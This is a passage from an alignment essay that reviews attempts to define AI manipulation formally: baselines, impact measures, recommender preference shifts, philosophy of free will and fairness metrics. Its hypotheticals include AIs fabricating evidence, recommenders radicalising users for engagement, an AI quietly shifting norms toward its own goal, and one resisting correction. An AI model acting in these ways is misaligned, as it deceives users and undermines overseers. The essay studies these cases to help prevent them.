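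The easiest baseline is the person's initial state. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that this works badly, because people change even when nobody manipulates them, and many of those changes are good. A news recommender that left its readers' beliefs as they were would be useless. A better baseline has to describe how the person would have changed anyway.

### If the AI had done nothing

Max Harms uses the null policy, the baseline in which the AI does nothing, in *Formal Faux Corrigibility* (2024), an essay that Byrnes discusses. Harms measures how manipulative a policy $\pi$ is by

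$$\text{manipulation}(\pi)=\frac{1+\max(0,\,-\text{empowerment}(\pi))}{\text{sim}\big(P(V\mid\pi),\,P(V\mid\pi_0)\big)}-1.$$

Here $V$ stands for the person's values and $\pi_0$ for the null policy. The similarity of the two probability distributions is 1 if they are identical and approaches 0 as they overlap less. Empowerment is the power she has under $\pi$ minus the power she would have under $\pi_0$. An AI that changes neither her values nor her power scores 0.

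Harms uses "power" to mean roughly that the world responds to what a person does in a way that suits her values. He imagines a queen who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders pizza 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. If her servants bring what she orders, her dinner is worth 70 on average, compared with about 13 if someone with random tastes had placed the order, so her power is about 57. If they ignore her orders, read her face and always bring pizza, she gets 80 every time but has no power.

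The other half of the formula, which measures similarity, can't distinguish honest persuasion from deception when both have the same effect on a person's values. Suppose a smoker might put either pleasure or health first, and that if the AI does nothing there is an 80% chance that she will put pleasure first. The AI could show her a real interview with a man dying of lung disease, or it could fabricate one. Suppose that either film would cut the chance to 30% without affecting her power. If we measure similarity by the overlap between her distributions of values with and without the film, it is $0.3+0.2=0.5$ for both films, and both score $1/0.5-1=1$. Any other measure of similarity would also give the two films equal scores, because they leave her with the same distribution of values.

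Harms himself says this is a bad way to measure changes in values. It discourages an AI from helping people change in ways they would want on reflection, even through something "as benign as talking about the history of philosophy". Byrnes thought Harms had understated the problem, since plain facts can also change what a person wants. Harms replied that the measure covers only terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake. Under this measure, the AI may tell someone that a shop is closed, which changes their plan to go there, but it shouldn't tell them harrowing stories about pigs that change how much they care about pigs. Byrnes then conceded that his criticism might be an overstatement, but he still doesn't know how to give an AI a goal that depends on such an abstract distinction.

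Under this reply, ordinary information no longer counts as manipulation, but neither do ordinary lies. Suppose the smoker already puts health first and smokes only because she thinks the risk is small. False statistics could make her stop just as true ones could, and neither would change her terminal values.

| What the AI shows her | What changes | Similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statistics | Her plan | 1 | 0 |
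| False statistics | Her plan | 1 | 0 |
| Interview with a real patient | Her values | 0.5 | 1 |
| Interview with an invented patient | Her values | 0.5 | 1 |

The empowerment term would detect a lie that made her worse at getting what she wants, but it could miss a lie that makes her stop smoking, since that lie might make her better at getting what she wants. The term also gives a positive score to an AI that locks her in a room, which is a serious wrong but hardly manipulation.

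It is also unclear what would happen if the AI did nothing. Its owners would probably replace it, and the replacement might change her values over the years. An AI would then score better on the measure if it made those changes itself. If a swindler would have changed her values, an AI that protects her from him moves her away from the baseline.

Harms suggests a baseline in which the AI does nothing only for the present moment. The AI could then protect her from the swindler, but the baseline would shift as she changed. Suppose the AI lowers the smoker's 80% to 30% in fifty steps of one percentage point. Each step has a similarity of 0.99 and scores about 0.01, for a total of about 0.5, which is half the score for making the whole change at once.

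A developer who used the null policy would therefore have to choose how long the AI's imagined inactivity lasts. She would also have to decide which wishes are terminal. If a man gives up bacon after learning about factory farms, for example, his earlier wish to eat it could be classed as terminal or not.

### Limiting the AI's impact

An impact measure penalises an AI for making large changes to the world compared with a baseline, such as doing nothing. It might discourage manipulation, because changing what someone wants can have large effects later. Byrnes objects that good advice also changes what people want, so a limit on impact would restrict good advice as well as manipulation.

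Armstrong doubts that an impact measure can be neutral about values. An AI that tidies a kitchen, for example, does something useful and has a low impact by human standards. But we can always invent a utility function that makes a tidy kitchen the worst possible outcome, and by that standard the AI's impact is enormous. Armstrong concludes that a measure has to include some human values to get the right answer.

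A commenter replied that the same reasoning would show that no AI can be friendly, because some utility function ranks the kindest possible act as the worst. The commenter argued that an AI doesn't need to be friendly by every conceivable standard, and that an impact measure likewise only has to work for reasonable standards. Armstrong answered that deciding which standards are reasonable requires values.

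The commenter thought very simple utility functions would be enough, such as one that rewards the AI for staying switched on or for seeing blue pixels. An AI that seized a power station would become much better at pursuing almost any goal, including those two. Developers could therefore discourage it from seizing power by penalising large changes in its ability to pursue these simple goals, without describing what people value.

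The commenter is right that Armstrong has no proof, and Armstrong said that his view rested more on experience than on a full formal argument. But a measure that counts blue pixels doesn't help much with manipulation. If an AI talks a woman out of her religion, it may see as many blue pixels afterwards as before. The measure would need some information about what matters to people to treat this as a bigger change than a new taste in biscuits. The commenter accepted a similar point, that an AI that only watches people could have little impact and still violate their privacy.

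### How people would have changed anyway

A recommender has to show its users something, so doing nothing can't serve as the baseline. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose a baseline of "natural" change. Ideally, this is how a user's preferences would develop if he had access to all the available content, could take it all in, and had full control over how his preferences changed. Nobody can collect data on such a user, so they substitute one who receives random recommendations.

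They then measure how far a recommender has moved someone from the baseline by

$$D=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t\cdot u_t^{\pi}-x_t\cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right],$$

where $x_t$ is the item he chooses at time $t$, $u_t^{\pi}$ is his preferences under the recommender and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is his preferences under the baseline. If he values a video at 9 and would have valued it at 2 with random recommendations, it adds 7 to the distance.

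The researchers tested this on simulated users who became more predictable if their preferences shifted in certain directions, which gave a recommender an incentive to shift them. A recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 by users' current preferences but −1.09 by their "natural" preferences, the ones they would have had with random recommendations. A second recommender, trained to do well by users' initial, current and natural preferences, scored 5.28 by current preferences and 4.57 by natural ones.

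So a recommender can stay close to a baseline without losing all its engagement, at least in a simulation. But the baseline may not be a good standard, because random recommendations influence people too, and the simulated users' preferences drifted under them. If nine in ten of a platform's videos were celebrity gossip, a random selection might give people a taste for gossip, and a recommender that got them interested in astronomy would count as departing further from the baseline. Carroll and colleagues present natural shifts as ones they somewhat trust, and treat a large departure as a reason to investigate. That is a sensible use for the measure, but the investigator would still need another way to recognise manipulation.

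*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses a baseline to remove the AI's motive for influencing people, rather than to penalise the influence. The paper calls part of the world a "delicate state" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm deliberately. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Under a path-specific objective, the AI gets credit only for effects that don't pass through the delicate state, so developers calculate its reward as if that state had developed the way it would have under some default action. The recommender in the previous section, which was rewarded for the clicks predicted from users' original preferences, is a special case.

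They illustrate the idea with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a man standing beside a river is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes him in and earns 10. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward for pushing him as if he were still standing there, so it gains nothing by doing so and goes the long way. If he falls in by accident, it takes the short way. This agent doesn't use him as a means to its end, but its objective also gives it no reason to pull him out.

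This is safe only if the delicate state is also "stable", meaning unlikely to go wrong when nobody is trying to change it. In a simulated recommender, the method slowed the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw. Farquhar and colleagues also describe a user whose favourite content happens to radicalise him. A recommender could radicalise him just by showing him what he likes, with no incentive to change his views.

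The paper acknowledges that deciding what is delicate is an ethical decision. Its simulation treats users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty to the platform, on the assumption that a platform may earn loyalty through good service. That seems fair until loyalty becomes compulsive use, and someone has to decide when that has happened.

### Eight ways to judge an AI when preferences change

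The 2024 paper by Carroll, Foote and colleagues, which described Alice and Bob, sets out a more general model. A standard model of an AI's decisions has states of the world, actions, rules for how actions change the state, and one reward function. Their model adds a set of "cognitive states" $\theta$, which include a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the AI's actions can move the person from one to another. A policy influences her if

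$$P(\theta_0,\ldots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi)\neq P(\theta_0,\ldots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_0),$$

that is, if her cognitive states over the $H$ steps have different probabilities than they would under the null policy.

This definition covers every kind of influence, good or bad. To find out which influence an AI should have, the researchers compared eight objectives it might pursue. One test case, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, involves a man named Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition. His AI assistant could motivate him to, but he would hate being a poet once he became one.

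| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The AI gains by making her easier to satisfy later |
| Final reward | The person at the end | The AI can change her until she approves |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can lock in her early views, and it turns Derek into a miserable poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have been without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on that, and it still pushes Derek into poetry |
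| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided her preferences develop as they would have without the AI | Often the AI may do nothing at all |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with no planning ahead | The AI is less capable, and clickbait can still pay |
| Privileged reward | One "correct" set of preferences | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person into someone who rejects it |
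| Unambiguous desirability | Every version of the person that the AI could bring about | Often only doing nothing passes |

Real-time reward can lead an AI to change a person's preferences, even though it sounds the fairest option because it judges each moment by the preferences of the person living through it. Suppose Bob loses 100 the first time the AI shows him a conspiracy theory, then becomes a believer and gains 100 each time after that. By the third showing he is 100 ahead, so an AI that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. More generally, in simple cases with two sets of preferences and no way back to the first, an AI that plans far enough ahead will provably always bring about the change if the person would be better satisfied on average afterwards.

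The last objective is the researchers' own proposal. It permits only policies that score at least as highly as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have, and selects the best of them. This is very cautious, partly because a policy can be ruled out by preferences the person would have only if the AI caused them. For example, an AI capable of making a woman hate dentists couldn't remind her to see hers. The researchers suggest that when no useful policy is permitted, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

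They also notice that a different story with the same numbers can change our judgment of whether the AI is manipulative. Suppose Bob is a boy whose AI tutor can give him piano lessons. He values a lesson at −100 now, but after the first one he would value lessons at +100. An AI that gives him lessons looks like a good teacher, although it changes his reward function exactly as the conspiracy theories did. A definition based only on the numbers in this model therefore can't count one case as manipulation without counting the other.

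### What the person would conclude after reflection

The piano lessons might seem acceptable because the boy would want them if he thought about it properly. Byrnes considers this kind of baseline. An AI would be counselling a person if it moved her towards what she would conclude after unlimited reflection, and manipulating her if it moved her away from that conclusion.

This baseline allows people to improve, which most of the others discourage. But it doesn't clearly settle whether the smoker was manipulated. If she would put health first after reflection, the invented patient brings her values closer to that but also leaves her falsely believing he existed, and someone has to decide which effect matters more.

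Byrnes is also unsure whether "what she would conclude" is well defined. With unlimited time she might go mad, and he wonders how many people would end up with true beliefs even under ideal conditions. He adds that an AI with this standard might resist correction from her and others as they are now. The standard would then be less a definition of manipulation than a different alignment goal, closer to teaching the AI human values as a whole.

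A comment on Byrnes's essay gives an example that makes the first worry more precise. Suppose certain experiences would change how much a person cares about cats compared with dogs, and each has half the effect of the one before. The first moves her by 1/2 in either direction, the second by 1/4, and so on. Depending on the order, she could end up anywhere from one unit closer to dogs to one unit closer to cats than where she started. Even with unlimited time, her final view would depend on where she began and which experiences came first.

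The example comes from an account of a proposal by the Alignment Research Center. On this account, an AI would take an action only if the person's possible future selves approved of it on the whole, including those who would exist if the AI had acted differently. Suppose an advert could make anyone who saw it want a world full of paperclips. The AI wouldn't show the person this advert, because most of her possible future selves would never have seen it and would hate that world. In the example of the cats and dogs, the future selves' views average out to her present view.

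The average depends on how much weight each future self gets. If one experience would move her one unit towards cats and nothing would move her towards dogs, giving equal weight to her future selves with and without that experience moves her half a unit towards cats. The proposal also lets her ignore future selves with crazy beliefs, but someone must first decide which beliefs are crazy.

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed a standard of this kind for humanity as a whole, "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. Carroll, Foote and colleagues classify it as a privileged reward, since someone has to make the normative choice to treat these preferences as the ones that count. Another commenter on Byrnes's essay doubts that such preferences exist, because people have contradictory desires.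 If so, making someone better informed may sharpen a conflict between her desires rather than settle it.

### Asking before and after

A developer could ask real people instead of imagining ideal ones. Asking them only after they have been influenced fails, as Bob's case showed, and Byrnes says the judgment should ideally come beforehand. People can often judge this in advance. Many refuse heroin although they know they would enjoy it and want more, and most distrust the opinions they would form while drunk.

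Asking for a person's approval only beforehand gives her earlier self too much authority. Someone who has never heard an argument may not want to hear it, and may later be glad that she did. A definition could require approval both before and after. Alice's AI would then probably count as manipulative, but so would a doctor who told a smoker the truth about her lungs when she didn't want to hear it.

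The question of what a person would have wanted also has to cover the method used to change them. Harms imagines that on Monday he wants to become someone who wants to exercise by Tuesday, but doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his neurons. Asking about the method also distinguishes the smoker's two films, which the null policy could not do. She might well agree to watch an interview with a real patient but refuse to let the AI frighten her with an invented one. The model of changing reward functions leaves out people's views of the method, and Carroll, Foote and colleagues suggest extending it so that people can rate changes to their own preferences directly.

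A commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that consent can turn manipulation into guidance, as in therapy or life coaching. Another replied that a fair number of people agree to therapy or coaching and later feel manipulated. When they consented, they were predicting that they would find the changes beneficial, and they didn't agree to everything the therapist or coach might do.

An AI could make the prediction more reliable by describing its influence in more detail, but it can't describe an argument completely without making it, so she would hear the argument before she could refuse. If the AI only outlines the argument, it has to choose what to mention, and it can slant that choice to get her agreement. Developers would have to decide how much she needs to know before her consent counts, and what the AI should do if she consents and later regrets it.

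## Does the concept of manipulation rest on a false idea of free will?

The baselines in the previous section all depend on the idea of what a person wants for herself, which Byrnes doubts is coherent. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he argues that people understand manipulation through a false picture of free will, and that a capable AI would find this picture of little use.

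He traces it to how people experience surprise. Someone watching a friend drink coffee can't predict exactly how her hand will move, but can predict that the coffee will reach her mouth. The observer explains this by saying that she wants the coffee, and treats the wanting as starting in her, with no earlier cause. People think of themselves in the same way. When they find a cause for a want, they feel less free. For example, a man who learns that a hormone from his empty stomach is making him want food may feel a little like a puppet.

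Byrnes applies this to an example in which Bob deceives Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it. People feel that the act began with Bob's will and that Ahmed was only Bob's instrument. They assign blame in a similar way, and would hold Bob at least partly responsible if he tricked Ahmed into robbing a bank.

The argument has five steps:

1. People picture a self whose wants have no prior cause.
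2. They think someone has manipulated a person when the person's act traces back to the other's will instead of his own.
3. No uncaused will exists. Even people's deepest desires come from their biology, their circumstances and what others do to them.
4. An AI that models people well will see this, so it will find no point in the chain of causes where a person's own will begins.
5. The AI's goals will depend on the concepts it uses to understand the world, so a desire not to manipulate people won't constrain it.

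This version is stricter than Byrnes's own. He calls his conclusion a current guess, and he told a commenter that the discussion of free will was meant as background. He wants readers to treat it as an open question whether manipulation is real in the way that socks are. Nobody doubts that socks exist, even without a mathematical definition of a sock.

### Do people believe in an uncaused will?

Byrnes's evidence for the first two steps is mostly his own account of how intuition works, and he says the picture is somewhat specific to mainstream Western culture. One commenter who grew up in that culture doesn't recognise the picture, and regards a choice as free even when, on another level, an algorithm could in theory describe the reasons behind it.

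Another commenter describes deception without mentioning free will. In this description, a speaker says something false or partly true that predictably gives the listener a mistaken belief, and the listener then acts in a way that serves the speaker's preferences. Byrnes replies that an example may leave out free will, but a lifetime of thinking in terms of free will still affects how people understand the concept. Even if he is right, a definition doesn't have to preserve everything people associate with a word.

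Some experimental evidence suggests that people trace acts back to other people's intentions. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) discusses a study by Dylan Murray and Tania Lombrozo. In one of its stories, someone drugs a businessman so that he desperately wants to kill, and he does. In another, a nut falls into his coffee, and he flips the table to avoid being scalded and kills the person in front of him. Other philosophers cite the study as evidence that people excuse a killer more readily when someone else intended the killing. De Marco and Cyr object that the drug also changes the businessman far more than the nut does, which could explain why people excuse him more readily in that story. Even if the original interpretation is correct, the study shows only that people care whose intention lay behind an act, not that they think the intention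 itself had no cause.

### From a false picture to an empty concept

A concept can remain useful even if the theory people attached to it is false. People had a false idea of "down", but "towards the centre of the Earth" serves nearly every purpose they had for the word. Byrnes accepts that many everyday physical concepts have rigorous counterparts of this kind, and that a muddled concept can be close to a precise one that captures much of what people meant.

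Rejecting the false picture of the will removes a reason to assume that manipulation can be defined, but it doesn't establish that it can't be. The rest of the case against a definition depends on whether anyone can find a replacement for that picture. Byrnes finds nothing in the alignment literature that solves his problem, including the baselines and the indifferent AI described in earlier sections. Philosophers of free will have also looked for a replacement, because they want to know whether people can be responsible for what they do if all their wants have causes.

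Most of their examples involve reprogramming a whole mind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls global manipulation, as opposed to ordinary manipulation. Few philosophers have studied how the two kinds are connected, and the entry names only two exceptions. We therefore cannot assume that a theory of global manipulation, such as brainwashing, also explains ordinary manipulation, such as guilt-tripping.

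### Pereboom's four cases

Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. Compatibilists hold that people could still act freely and be responsible in such a world, and incompatibilists deny it. Derk Pereboom, an incompatibilist, argues from four stories about Professor Plum, who murders Ms White for selfish reasons. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, summarises them as follows:

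1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to deliberate. This makes his reasoning more selfish and ensures that he decides to kill her.
2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but they don't intervene later.
3. Plum's home and community trained him rigorously to reason that way.
4. Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic world.

Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum isn't responsible when the neuroscientists press the button. He then argues that no difference between one story and the next could make Plum responsible, so Plum isn't responsible in the ordinary story either. In all four stories, causes beyond Plum's control determined his decision.

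This is close to Byrnes's argument, because in both, an ordinary person's wants come from outside him just as a manipulated person's do. The compatibilist Michael McKenna takes the four stories in reverse, starting with the ordinary Plum. He argues that an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that this Plum is responsible, and that if the four stories really are alike, she should stay undecided about the neuroscientists' victim as well.

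Developers may not need to settle this dispute. Pereboom claims that the stories don't differ in any way that matters to Plum's responsibility, but only the first involves someone pressing a button to alter his reasoning. A developer could forbid an AI to do that even if nobody is ever responsible for anything. The lack of an uncaused will therefore seems to be a bigger problem for a theory of blame than for a rule about influence, though this is an inference from Pereboom's argument and not a point he makes himself.

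### Responding to reasons

Many compatibilists say that people act freely when they respond to reasons in the right way. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza require that an action come from a "moderately reasons-responsive mechanism", roughly a process that would often have led to a different action if there had been good reason for one. A woman who takes an umbrella because it is raining meets this condition if she would have left it at home on a dry day, no matter how many causes her decision has.

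This gives a meaning to "acting on one's own will" that doesn't require an uncaused cause. But it isn't enough to identify manipulation, because Pereboom stipulates that Plum meets the condition in all four stories. De Marco and Cyr discuss a similar example, from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*. Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth until psychologists replace her values with a murderer's while she sleeps. When she wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour, she deliberates properly. She checks the desire against her values, finds that it fits, plans the murder and carries it out.

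Harry Frankfurt accepted that people are responsible for what they do with a new character even if a manipulator gave it to them, because he held that responsibility depends only on the structure of a person's mind when they act. Most people find this hard to believe. But even if Frankfurt is right about responsibility, the psychologists still did something to Sally that a developer would want to forbid an AI from doing.

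Other compatibilists look at how a person acquired her values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* compares this with sunburn, which is only sunburn if the sun caused it, however the skin looks. On "bypassing" theories, Sally's new values are a problem because she acquired them in a way that bypassed her capacity to assess, endorse and sustain values for herself. Under these theories, whether her will is her own depends on its history, which can consist entirely of ordinary causes.

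Bypassing theories don't require a manipulator, though. Natalie is as kind as Sally was, and a freak electromagnetic storm changes her overnight in the same way. The theories treat the two women alike. De Marco defends them against the argument that such cases favour theories that focus on the manipulator. A developer could find this useful, because a rule against causing such changes would apply whether or not the AI intended them.

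The rule would be a good start on brainwashing, but it would miss most ordinary manipulation. Ahmed thinks about what Bob tells him, so Bob doesn't bypass his judgment, just as the mother's guilt trip doesn't bypass her daughter's. The rule might also be too strict. Mele describes Carl, who has sworn off snacks but occasionally gives in to a resistible urge. If subliminal messages cause one such urge a day, they bypass his control over his mental life, but few people would say he is no longer responsible for eating the snack. De Marco and Cyr note that everyday influences may often work like this, and that bypassing theorists have had to refine their accounts to allow for it.

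### Whose will explains the act?

Gideon Yaffe's theory is closer to the everyday idea that Byrnes describes. Yaffe imagines someone raising a child in a dark room to make him too docile to rebel against a monarch. Bad luck could confine and shape another child in the same way. But if the first child began to turn out differently, his captor would put him back on course, so the captor leaves him with fewer possible lives than bad luck would.

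Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias give a more formal version of a similar idea, which De Marco and Cyr explain and criticise. Deery and Nahmias define the "causal source" of an action as the earlier cause that has the strongest relation to it. A relation is stronger if it predicts the action under a wider range of changes to both the cause and the background conditions. The source can have causes of its own, as long as it explains the action better than they do.

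Byrnes's example shows how this might work. Suppose a drinks machine has a red button for tea and a blue one for coffee, and Ahmed asks Bob which is which. Bob privately wants Ahmed to press a particular button. He can either tell the truth or say that this button gives whichever drink Ahmed wants.

| Ahmed wants | Bob wants him to press | If Bob tells the truth | If Bob lies to get his way |
|---|---|---|---|
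| Tea | Red | Red | Red |
| Tea | Blue | Red | Blue |
| Coffee | Red | Blue | Red |
| Coffee | Blue | Blue | Blue |

The button Ahmed presses depends on what Ahmed wants when Bob tells the truth, and on what Bob wants when Bob lies. This holds even if Ahmed wants tea only because the weather is cold. The weather explains his choice less well than his wish does, because cold weather would not have led him to press the red button if he disliked tea or had just drunk some.

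Deery and Nahmias wrote about responsibility, so applying their account to Ahmed goes beyond what they argue. But if their account is right, the fourth step of Byrnes's argument needs more support. An AI with a better model of Ahmed and Bob could fill in the table more accurately. It would find no uncaused will in either man, but it would still find that only one of them explained the choice of button.

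Tierney and Glick (2020), in *Desperately seeking sourcehood*, argue that the account's two kinds of strength can conflict. In their example, a mob boss orders a killing and leaves the details to a hitman. The boss's decision is the more stable cause of the murder, but the hitman's decision is the better guide to how and when it happens, so on this account neither is the source. An AI that talked someone into buying a car, but let her choose the model, might likewise not count as the source of her purchase.

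In De Marco and Cyr's counterexample, a trainee neurosurgeon tries to turn a kind woman called Nelida into a killer. He succeeds by pure luck, and his later operations on other patients fail. A slight change in his plan or the circumstances would have ruined Nelida's operation, so his decision is only weakly related to the murder she commits. Under the definition, Nelida herself is therefore the source of the murder, even though he plainly manipulated her. The definition would be better at detecting an AI that steers people reliably than one that succeeds once by chance.

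Honest persuasion may be a more serious difficulty for alignment. Suppose a doctor is determined to get a patient to quit smoking, and answers each of her objections with another true fact until she quits. The doctor resembles the AI Byrnes hopes for, which keeps working on its explanation until people understand. The doctor's aim predicts what the patient does under a wide range of circumstances, much as Bob's did. One could add that the doctor would not have argued this way if smoking were harmless, so the patient's choice also depends on the facts. That seems to be the right distinction, but it requires saying which facts are good reasons for her, a problem that ordinary theories of manipulation also face.

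Buckareff's own reply to Pereboom is narrower. He argues that when neuroscientists determine Plum's decision directly, the decision isn't an exercise of Plum's agency, because the causal path runs through someone else's intentional action. He adds that a device carrying out its designer's intentions would have the same effect. His argument would apply to an AI that controlled a person's brain, but not to one that talked to that person.

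### Agency and prediction

In another of Mele's stories, the goddess Diana creates a human embryo knowing exactly what the resulting man will do thirty years later. An AI that could predict people this well might see them the way Byrnes says a programmer sees code, as one more system that responds to interventions. Deery and Nahmias argue in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails* that determinism doesn't make perfect prediction possible in a world with laws like ours. But an AI doesn't need perfect prediction to control someone, since, as De Marco and Cyr point out, people manipulate each other without it.

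Byrnes also considers a proposal that agency depends on imperfect prediction. A chess novice can't predict a grandmaster's next move, but can predict that the grandmaster will win. The alignment researcher Abram Demski calls this "Vingean agency", after the writer Vernor Vinge, who discussed the difficulty of predicting anyone smarter than oneself. This kind of agency is relative to an observer and disappears if the observer becomes able to calculate every move.

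That need not make it unreal. Byrnes borrows a comparison with temperature from Wentworth. Someone who knew the velocity of every particle in a gas could track the particles and do without temperature, yet temperature is a respectable concept in physics. One could add that the same person could still calculate the temperature, just as an AI that could predict the grandmaster could still work out that her human opponents can't predict her.

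Byrnes objects that Vingean agency concerns how people pursue what they want, while manipulation can change what they want. Suppose an AI brainwashes him into wanting as many paperclips as possible, and he devises a brilliant plan for making them. Observers can predict the paperclips but not the plan, so he is as much a Vingean agent as before. This seems to rule out using Vingean agency alone as the test for manipulation.

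In reply, Demski turns to people's views of their own future opinions. He uses the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, which for beliefs says

$$P_{\text{now}}(A\mid P_{\text{later}}(A)=r)=r.$$

If a person learns that she will later give $A$ a probability of $r$, she should give it that probability now. Demski calls a process of changing one's mind "legitimate" if it satisfies this principle.

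Suppose a woman thinks a plan has a 50% chance of being safe, and learns that after talking to an AI she will put the chance at 90%. If 90% of the plans people feel that confident about after talking to the AI turn out to be safe, she should move to 90% now. If the AI makes everyone that confident about every plan, her later confidence is no evidence that this one is safe, and she should stay at 50%. She therefore has a reason to distrust the second AI that doesn't assume her present opinion is uncaused.

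However, the principle isn't enough on its own. The prosecutor who designs his investigation to win convictions passes the test, because whenever the investigation points to guilt, the judge puts the chance of guilt at 50%, and half of those defendants really are guilty. An AI that chose its evidence in the same way would pass too. Demski wants the idea to cover preferences as well as beliefs, but for preferences he expects the question of what makes a change legitimate to be as complex as human values. Byrnes thought "legitimate" was a helpful word, probably better than "not manipulating", but not a True Name.

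### Wentworth's convergence argument

Wentworth thinks manipulation has a True Name, though he doesn't say what it is. He suggests that general intelligence works by dividing problems into smaller ones and giving each to a part of the system that can divide it again. A part might do better at its own task by overwriting another part's goal to get its help. If this happened all the time, the system couldn't carry out any complicated plan, so an intelligence built this way must stop its parts from manipulating one another. More speculatively, he suggests that there is a natural way to do this, which different minds would converge on and humans may already use.

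Byrnes answers with the example of a man who wants to look nice tonight and has ten minutes to dry a wet wool sweater. The dryer's hottest setting would dry it in time but shrink it. Byrnes thinks the man avoids that setting because no separate part of his mind has drying the sweater as its own goal. He attends to the sweater as one might attend to a corner of a large painting, with the rest still in the back of his mind. He only really cares about looking nice, so he puts that ahead of drying the sweater when the two conflict.

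Wentworth replied that the risk is slightly different, in that the effort to dry the sweater would draw attention away from everything else. He said people do get so caught up in a subgoal that they forget what it was for. Byrnes agreed, but said that people later notice they have missed their real goal and learn from it. He concluded that an AI should keep its supervisor's preferences in mind and drop ideas that would bother her, and noted that many people already treat that as the obvious plan.

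Another commenter pointed out that the puzzle remains even if minds have no separate parts. Someone who needs to buy food might set a reminder, but he wouldn't think of making himself vomit so that he would be hungrier later and more likely to go shopping. Byrnes's account can explain why only the reminder is an acceptable way to influence his future self, since the man also cares about his health and comfort. But this explanation relies on his other preferences, not on a general rule against manipulation.

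A further doubt comes from Byrnes's comments on a different proposal, Jacob Cannell's idea that an AI might learn to protect its own power to act and then extend this protection to people. An AI that wants paperclips has a simple reason to protect that goal, since losing it would mean fewer paperclips. People, however, are still finding out what they want, and they object to manipulation partly because it interferes with how they find out. Wentworth's parts seem closer to the paperclip AI. Each has a goal that the larger system gave it, so it is fairly clear what overwriting that goal would mean. Even if all advanced minds share a rule for protecting assigned goals, that rule may not determine how an AI should advise someone who hasn't made up her mind.

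### Would a real distinction constrain an AI?

Byrnes compares the everyday idea of the will to the impression that the moon follows people as they walk at night. A NASA engineer can have this impression and still plot a course to the moon, because she uses physics to do it. Byrnes fears that an AI would likewise plan with its best model of human behaviour, while its concept of manipulation belonged to a cruder model that no longer affected its plans.

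Byrnes adds that people call influence "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't, just as someone might call himself firm and his opponent stubborn. People who become good at changing what others want tend to describe their work as inspiration or leadership. He cites the title of the book *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, which uses "influence" rather than "manipulate".

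Approval can't be the whole difference. People can say that an interrogator manipulated a terrorist and also that he was right to do it, and a patient can hate what her doctor tells her without thinking that the doctor manipulated her. Byrnes himself treats approval as only one part of the concept. But even a partial bias can be dangerous in an AI that judges its own conduct. Byrnes imagines an AI that wants to follow social norms and avoid manipulating people, but also wants paperclips. It might gradually shift the norms in favour of paperclips and regard each step as helpful advice.

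This is a good reason not to let an AI be the only judge of whether it is manipulating people, but a weaker reason to think that a sophisticated AI must ignore the concept. A chess program can follow the rules of chess even though physics has no category for a bishop, and an AI could follow a rule about manipulation while knowing that wills have causes. It would need a lasting motive to follow the rule, though, and Byrnes doesn't know how to train one into the AI he studies, a hypothetical system with motives modelled loosely on those of the human brain, because his methods suit only goals that are simple, concrete or closely tied to people's feelings. He offers no opinion on whether it would be easier with language models.

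He also finds some hope in the fact that people have accomplished a great deal, and often help one another reliably, despite being confused about free will. An early AI might develop the same confused intuitions and be useful for a long time before it outgrew them, perhaps long enough to get humanity through the most dangerous period.

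## What happened when other moral concepts were made precise?

It is hard to tell in advance whether a concept is too confused to define, but the results of formally defining other disputed concepts provide some evidence.

Mathematicians were very successful in making Krueger's own example, "number", precise. They split it into cardinals and ordinals, and gave each kind its own arithmetic. The two kinds agree on finite collections, so everything people already knew about counting them remained true. Mathematicians could keep both kinds, and no one's liberty depended on which they used.

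### Fairness

Krueger mentions in *Conceptual Analysis for AI Alignment* that machine-learning researchers were already analysing fairness intensively. Much of that work grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, software that many US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, a 2016 journalistic investigation, checked the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county against whether they faced new charges over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had labelled 44.9% of the black defendants and 23.5% of the white ones as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled 28.0% of the black defendants and 47.7% of the white ones as lower risk.

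Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder by other researchers, blamed ProPublica's conclusion on faulty statistics. The two sides were relying on different definitions of fairness, which Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, states precisely:

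- *Calibration.* At every score, the same proportion of each group reoffends.
- *Predictive parity.* Among people with a high-risk label, the same proportion of each group reoffends.
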